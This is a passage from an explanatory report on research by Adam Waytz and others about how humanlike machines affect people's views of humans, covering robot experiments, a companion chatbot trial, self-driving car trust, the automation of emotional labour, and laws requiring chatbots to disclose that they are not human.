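| Fully human | 90 | 0.5 | 90 |

The mere tool doesn't lower the rating of humans, because nobody includes it in their idea of a human. The machine with some feelings lowers the rating by five points. The almost human machine gets more weight but lowers it by only three, because its own rating is closer to that of humans. The actual ratings in the gift-card experiment would fit a weight of about 0.13 for the empathic AI, assuming that the unfeeling AI had no weight.

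If the real process resembles this formula, the damage should be greatest for machines that seem partly human and should shrink as machines become more convincing. It would then be risky to extrapolate from a dancing robot to a chatbot that some users regard as a full person. Kim and McGill also expect that the relationship may not be linear, but for a different reason. Very lifelike androids can make people feel that their human identity is threatened, and people might respond by insisting on the humanity of other people.

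### When machines make people seem more human

The opposite of assimilation is contrast, in which comparison with machines makes humans seem more distinctively human. Kim and McGill illustrate the difference with earlier research on athletes. People saw themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. Jordan was so extreme an example that they used him as the standard for judging themselves.

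Kim and McGill produced the same reversal with Atlas. They showed 451 people the video of the robot either dancing or doing parkour. Some also read that it could see infrared and ultraviolet light, X-rays and heat. The figures are average dehumanization scores for people in general.

| Video | Ordinary abilities | Superhuman vision |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

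The dancing robot led to more dehumanization than the parkour robot when it had ordinary abilities but less when it had superhuman vision, and the two effects were about the same size. In a separate test, 308 people saw no less of a mind in the robot with superhuman vision. So attributing a mind to a machine does not by itself lower people's view of humans. People also have to see the machine as the same kind of thing as a human, and one paragraph about X-ray vision was enough to prevent that. The result also counts against the idea that machines dehumanize people by making humans look incompetent, because the more capable robot should then have increased dehumanization more.

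Other research suggests contrast may be common. In *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reported six studies with 3,312 participants. They reasoned that robots might make differences between groups of humans look small. Christians and Muslims, for example, hold different beliefs but are both flesh and blood.

In one of the six studies, 729 people imagined being treasurer of a future community and divided bonuses averaging $100 per worker. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average. When the community also contained robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and members of other groups as doctors, politicians or their children's spouses. Those who also rated a humanoid robot for these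 roles rated the human groups about eight points higher on a 100-point scale. The higher ratings may reflect the comparison with a robot more than any reduction in prejudice.

The average effect across the six studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in one study reminding people of robots had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and his colleagues also found that, across 37 nations, open prejudice had risen more in the countries that had automated fastest. This is closer to what Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found about immigration. Jackson and his colleagues suggest that robots may unite people when the robots look like a separate group, and divide people when automation looks like an economic change that leaves fewer jobs.

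These studies measured prejudice between groups, not how much of a mind people see in humans. A participant could see all humans as a little more mechanical and still treat Black and white workers more equally. But the studies do cast doubt on any general rule that thinking about robots makes people treat one another worse.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether learning about advances in AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human, in research they summarize for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They divided human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those that seem distinctively human, such as humor, beliefs and personality. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes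 of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential to being human. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not rate the shared traits as less essential. Santoro and Monin call this pattern the "AI Effect". In another experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving also produced it.

The AI Effect resembles contrast, but it concerns what people think a human should be rather than how they judge any particular human. A customer who has come to regard warmth as the mark of humanity may see a call-center worker who reads from a script in a flat voice as less human. This example is speculative, but it shows why the AI Effect doesn't refute Kim and McGill. Their account draws on the effect, because if feeling is what separates humans from machines, a machine that appears to feel removes the main difference.

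Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. Their list of distinctively human traits included having a personality and a sense of humor, and today's chatbots display something like both. The researchers leave open whether people will keep finding new traits to set themselves apart or stop trying.

### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

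People may talk to a chatbot every day for years, far longer than the minute or so that a robot video lasts. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closer to ordinary use in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

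The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. If talking to a human-like machine quickly made people treat friends and family worse, the trial might have shown some sign of it. But ten minutes a day is not much. The main outcome measures also did not include how much of a mind participants saw in other people, so the trial can't show whether they came to think a little less of strangers or call-center staff.

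Averages may also hide differences between users. Among those who chatted with Replika, people who humanized it more reported a larger effect on their social interactions and relationships, with a correlation of 0.52. They mostly described this effect as helpful, although the argument's four premises imply that it should have been harmful. By the final day, the correlation between humanizing the chatbot and reporting a benefit was 0.71.

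These reports need some caution. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, but not to humanize it, so people who give generous ratings may have rated both the chatbot and its benefits highly. Even among people who played word games, those who attributed more human qualities to the games reported larger social effects, with a correlation of 0.33. A separate 18-item scale of social health showed no relationship with humanizing the chatbot. People who believe Replika has improved their friendships may also be mistaken, and no one surveyed their friends to check.

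In the trial, participants who wanted company and support at the start humanized Replika more over the following weeks, as the 2007 theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would suggest. But how lonely they were at the start was not reliably related to how much they humanized it. This may be because some lonely people have given up on company and so have less reason to look for it in a machine.

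## His advice to organizations and designers, and whom he holds responsible

Kim and McGill's results give designers a reason to be wary of machines that seem to have feelings, which Waytz had recommended ten years earlier. In 2014, he was concerned that people distrusted technology that could do a job well, and human-like features looked like a remedy. BizEd (2014) reported that he and his co-authors took no position on whether more automation would be good for society but thought it was probably inevitable.

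### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether people trust a self-driving car more when it seems to have a mind. They put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered much the same script.

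About six minutes into the second of two drives, another vehicle pulled out and struck the participant's car. The crash was practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. The researchers recorded heart rates, and students later watched videos of the participants and rated how startled each one looked. In the last three rows of this table, 0 is roughly the average for all participants.

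| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind that people saw in the car (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust that people reported | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the plain self-driving car, and they trusted the car more on a measure that combined calmness with questionnaire answers. On the questionnaire alone, they did not report reliably more trust. They did not like Iris reliably more either, although Kellogg Insight's *Take 5* (2017) introduced the experiment with Waytz's remark that "when you humanize technology, people tend to like it more". Calmness is also an uncertain sign of trust, because a familiar voice might soothe people whatever they thought of the driving.

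The difference in blame matters to manufacturers, and General Motors helped to pay for the research. Blaming Iris less was fair because the other driver caused the crash. The experiment can't show whether people would also blame a named car less if it had caused the crash. A name and a voice don't improve a car's steering, so the extra trust is useful only if the car is reliable.

All four questions about the car's mind concerned its competence: how smart it was, and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. In Kim and McGill's experiments, a machine that seemed clever but not warm did not lower people's view of humans. A car like Iris may therefore do little to lower it, unless its voice also makes the car seem warm, which these questions would not have measured.

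Waytz and colleagues also suggested that if a voice makes a car seem to have a mind, taking away a person's voice might make that person seem to have less of one. They cited experiments in which participants judged someone less thoughtful and rational after reading an interview than after hearing it. A company that moves its call-center workers to text chat may lead customers to see them as less thoughtful and rational.

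### Which jobs people will give to robots

Waytz and Norton (2014), in *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, studied "botsourcing", their word for replacing human workers with robots. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 103 participants rated how comfortable they would be with robots taking over their own work. On average, they were uncomfortable with robots doing either kind of task they were asked about, but more so with tasks that required feeling (2.57 on a seven-point comfort scale) than with tasks that required thinking (3.17).

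The wording of a job description made a similar difference. Another 54 people read about six jobs, including heart surgeon and reference librarian, in versions that stressed either thought or emotion. Their comfort with a robot doing the job averaged 4.01 when the description stressed thought and 3.34 when it stressed emotion. An employer could use this finding to make people more willing to accept a robot without improving the robot or changing the job.

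Some jobs are emotional however an employer describes them, so Waytz and Norton varied the robot's appearance instead of the job description. They asked 153 people which of two robots they would rather see replace therapists, social workers and preschool teachers. Participants chose the baby-faced robot, which most of them thought more capable of feeling, 59% of the time. With a different pair of robots, 86% of 167 people preferred the more emotional-looking one for such jobs, while 71% preferred the other for jobs such as data analysis. A small majority also found the emotional-looking robot creepier, though this result was not quite statistically reliable.

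Participants had to pick one of the robots and could not ask for a person. A designer can learn from the results which robot people would prefer as a therapist, but not whether they want a robot therapist.

In the final experiments, which involved no robots, Americans imagined they were chief executives who had to send jobs abroad. They rated the average Chinese citizen 4.05 out of 7 for being "robotic", compared with 1.74 for the average Australian, and they were more inclined to send thinking jobs to China and feeling jobs to Australia. The same pattern appeared with Germans and Spaniards, and with the English and the Irish. People can evidently think of others as machine-like without a machine in front of them, and the stereotype could deprive some workers of jobs that involve care.

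In *How to Make Robots Seem Less Creepy*, Waytz and Norton (2014) gave readers of *The Wall Street Journal* advice based on the research. They suggested that robots in emotional jobs should "seem more like real people", and named five features that help, including a face, preferably with wide eyes and a small chin, and a human-sounding voice. A robot should also mimic its user, for example by nodding when the user nods, and seem empathic. A travel website can seem empathic by announcing that it is searching 100 sites for the customer.

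Waytz and Norton's last suggestion was to make robots slightly unpredictable, which fits Waytz's finding that people see more of a mind in gadgets that behave erratically. They also cited a five-month study in which toddlers responded best to a classroom robot when its behavior varied. The advice is easier to accept for a robot that plays with children than for one that hands out medicine.

Most of these features make a machine seem able to feel, and Kim and McGill's results are a reason to avoid this. Waytz and Norton examined whether people would accept the robot, but not how a robot therapist might affect the way patients see human therapists.

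### Dividing the work

By 2019, Waytz was advising managers on which tasks to give machines. He set out his advice in the Kellogg Insight podcast *How You Should Divvy Up Work Between People and Machines* and in an article that IndustryWeek reprinted as *Creating a Human-Friendly Workplace in an Age of Automation* (2019).

Waytz would leave moral judgments to people. His example is Amazon, which used an algorithm to choose which ZIP codes would get same-day delivery. The algorithm considered factors such as the location of shipping centers and had no data on race, but it disproportionately left out mostly Black neighborhoods. Amazon then extended the service to many of them. Waytz concludes that someone should check whom an algorithm leaves out. The case supports him, but it also shows that employing people is not enough, because outside reporters, at Bloomberg News, found the problem.

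Waytz advises giving machines the dull, repetitive work. For example, MIT researchers built a platform that searches huge amounts of data for signs of a cyberattack and passes a sample of its findings to human analysts, who mark the false alarms. The platform then learns from their corrections. In his slides, Waytz reported that it detected 85% of attacks, and that without human feedback its false-positive rate would have been about 20% to 25%. He reasons partly that sifting through thousands of emails wears people out, while investigating a suspicious one engages them. On that reasoning, a manager might leave some interesting work to people even after a machine has learned to do it.

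Waytz recommends giving machines some emotional labor, the work of showing empathy and managing one's own feelings as part of a job. For example, Pepper, a humanoid robot that reads people's faces and responds to their emotions, can give directions and answer questions about parking in a hospital, so that doctors and nurses save their emotional energy for patients who need it. He also cites software that recognizes a bank's customers by voice. Customers no longer have to prove who they are, so they are less annoyed by the time they reach a person. Waytz's slides describe a European bank that used such a system for high-profile clients. Calls became 15 seconds shorter, and 93% of the clients rated the system nine out of ten.

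Waytz also recommends giving people more varied work. A chatbot can follow a script, so the shoe retailer Zappos lets its telephone staff handle calls without one. To encourage sociability, he suggests connecting workers with the people they serve, as the 2016 essay advised, and letting staff give part of a bonus to charity. He also wants companies to take leisure seriously. He prefers longer vacations and fewer emails after hours to food trucks and foosball tables, which keep employees at the office.

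Workers who feel threatened by automation may prioritize creative skills. Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki reported nine studies with 2,320 participants in *Poets Over Quants* (2025). Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* (2026) describes one in which 295 people imagined they had just graduated from college. Half read about competing for jobs with AI and automation, and half about competing with immigrants and foreign workers. Everyone then chose three skills from a list of 12 to highlight in a cover letter. Those who had read about automation put more weight on creative skills. In other experiments, science and engineering students and graphic designers who read about the threat of automation leaned toward further training in creative rather than technical skills.

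Participants did not emphasize social skills in the same way, Gamez-Djokic told PsyPost in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*. A company that follows Waytz's advice on sociability may therefore have to promote skills that its own staff are neglecting. Most of the studies predate the wide use of ChatGPT, but participants in two further experiments in 2023 showed the same preference for creativity even after learning what generative AI could create. The researchers do not claim that creative work is safe from automation. Their research is about what people believe AI can do, as Esade observes in *The invisible shift*, a report on a talk Waytz gave in 2025.

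### When a robot does the caring

Waytz's two examples of emotional labor differ in what the machine takes over. The bank's software removes an irritating task and leaves the conversation to a person. Nobody has to think that the software has feelings, and the customer may treat the worker better. Pepper takes over the conversation itself by appearing to care.

Pepper therefore raises both of the worries about technology discussed in this report. In 2016, Keywell and Waytz regretted that automation makes workers and customers "miss" one another, and a visitor who asks a robot about parking doesn't talk to the receptionist. Pepper is also the kind of emotional, human-like machine that Kim and McGill warn about. It could spare nurses some tiresome conversations but make visitors a little colder in the remaining ones. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

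Waytz's case also depends on what a hospital does with the time it saves. Contact improves where it matters most if nurses get longer with frightened patients, but nurses gain nothing if the hospital employs fewer of them. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch, who builds virtual humans, describes a worse possibility in How We Get To Next's *Let Robots Handle Your Emotional Burnout at Work*: companies could reserve human service for an elite and leave everyone else to machines. The article adds that women hold most of the service jobs at risk. New America's *Your Robot Doesn't Love You Back* warns of "mass emotional deskilling", meaning that people who leave emotional work to machines may get worse at it. These are predictions of harms that a survey of satisfied callers would not detect.

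In the same 2019 article that recommended giving machines emotionally taxing work, Waytz said that robots "have not caught up with us yet on social intelligence, empathy". The recommendation is compatible with this remark if the machines handle only simple requests. The robot Pepper, for example, needed little empathy to explain the parking. How We Get To Next quoted a reporter who complained that Pepper's replies sounded canned.

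The remark now holds only in part. Chatbots give many people a sense of emotional support. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper, cites studies in several countries that link attachment to chatbots with feeling supported, less lonely and free from judgment. But in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of mental health care from the same year, 17 of 27 studies reported that chatbots could not detect nonverbal cues. A therapist can notice that a client who says "I'm fine" is crying, but a text chatbot can't. Another review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found five papers that treat chatbots' lack of genuine empathy as a risk, partly because vulnerable users may mistake their replies for real care.

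Waytz's remark still holds for reading a person's face and for actually caring, as far as anyone can tell. It holds much less well for making people feel heard. Machines' success at this also makes the advice to hand them emotional labor riskier than it was in 2019, because Kim and McGill's results depend on how much a machine seems to feel, whether or not it feels anything.

### Telling people what they are talking to

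LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* summarizes the design advice that follows from Kim and McGill's research, which is that companies should stress how AI differs from humans, highlight its non-human abilities, and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. The dancing robot experiment supports highlighting non-human abilities, since giving the robot superhuman vision reversed its effect. The evidence for reminders is weaker, since none of the five main experiments tested a reminder on its own.

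The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* says that boasting about an AI's superhuman powers can hurt a brand, especially among people who are anxious about AI. It suggests presenting AI as highly capable at particular tasks and making clear that it is not conscious. This seems compatible with Kim and McGill's advice, since it would still set the machine apart from people.

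Other researchers have warned that stressing the difference between people and machines can do harm. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* about laws that require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Campos-Castillo explained the argument to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*. A New York law requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours and to say that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". A similar California law focuses more narrowly on minors.

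People who grow attached to chatbots generally already know that they are not human, though lawmakers hope that reminders of this will keep people from becoming too dependent. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. The user grieved when an update made the chatbot colder, despite recognizing that it was not a person.

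Campos-Castillo also fears that reminders could make matters worse. Someone who believes a machine won't judge them may confide more in it, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder may also make lonely people aware that their only companion isn't real. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad that they were confiding in an AI because they had no one else to turn to. In the worst case, Campos-Castillo suggests, a vulnerable person might attempt suicide to "join" the chatbot.

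The paper offers reasons for concern and calls for research, but it does not show that the New York reminders have hurt anyone. Its authors think reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

The two sets of advice conflict less than they seem to. Kim and McGill want to protect human staff from customers, while the reminder laws are meant to protect users from dependence. Telling a customer "You are now speaking to Maria, who works in our Leeds office" helps Maria and harms no one. A company can also say that its program compares thousands of fares in a second, which marks it as a machine without telling a lonely person that nobody cares about them. The advice does conflict for companion chatbots, which sell the appearance of feeling. For teenagers,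 *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends warm replies that are honest about the chatbot's nature and don't suggest that it has needs the user must meet.

Making a chatbot a little less affectionate might not help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a four-week study, found that users became most attached to AI that sought a relationship to a moderate degree. Toning down a very clingy chatbot could therefore make it more appealing.

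### Whether to blame people or machines

In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023), Waytz and the neuroscientist Moran Cerf accept that AI poses real risks, possibly including existential ones. But they argue that the public should worry more about people, who already cause the same harms, and that the attention to AI distracts from them.

Cerf and Waytz cite a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which false news spread faster than true news mainly because humans passed it on. They also cite an IBM study that attributed 95% of security breaches to human error. But people ran almost everything until recently, so they were bound to have caused most of the harm. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how the danger will change as machines do more, and Cerf and Waytz acknowledge that AI can produce misinformation on an unparalleled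 scale.

Their better point is that AI should be judged by whether it does a task better than people, though critics often ask whether it does the task perfectly. A self-driving car that sometimes crashes may still save lives if human drivers crash more. This comparison works well where people and machines do the same job, but it is harder to apply to harms that no person could cause alone.

Cerf and Waytz apply this standard to bias as well. Researchers found that an algorithm for scoring patients' health risks underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it measured illness by the cost of care. They could easily correct the algorithm once they found the fault, whereas a biased manager is harder to fix. Cerf and Waytz call it "at best, questionable" that humans should stay in charge of hiring and lending. This is in tension with Waytz's 2019 advice to leave moral judgments to people.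 The health example suggests a compromise, since people discovered the unfairness and the corrected algorithm could apply the remedy to every patient.

Cerf and Waytz argue in their essay that a company doesn't have to dismiss its customer service staff just because a machine can do the work, and that many customers would rather wait in a queue for a person. "Blaming technology lets people off the hook," they write. Keywell and Waytz had blamed automation itself for dehumanizing people, but they too addressed their remedies to organizations that could choose differently.

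The trouble with this argument is that "people" covers everyone from the programmer to the customer, and design and incentives shape what each of them does. A manager whose competitors have all replaced their call centers with chatbots still has a choice, but she may lose the business if she keeps the staff. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning is also making a choice, but *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion chatbots that unlock new abilities with frequent use, or seem to need the user to come back every day. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* warns that companies may encourage excessive dependence in pursuit of profit. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, the American consumer group Public Citizen also blames businesses' design choices.

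Cerf and Waytz could accept all of this, because designers and executives are people too, but it changes the advice that follows from their argument. If a product steers its users, changing the product, or the rules and rewards under which companies build it, will achieve more than urging users to choose better.

According to the essay's notes on contributors, Waytz "has consulted with Google on its chatbot, Bard", although the formal disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. A chatbot maker has an obvious interest in the view that humans are the greater danger, though the consultancy doesn't make the argument wrong. Cerf and Waytz open the essay by noting that a cynic might regard AI companies' warnings as good publicity. A cynic could also see the essay's reassurance about AI that way.
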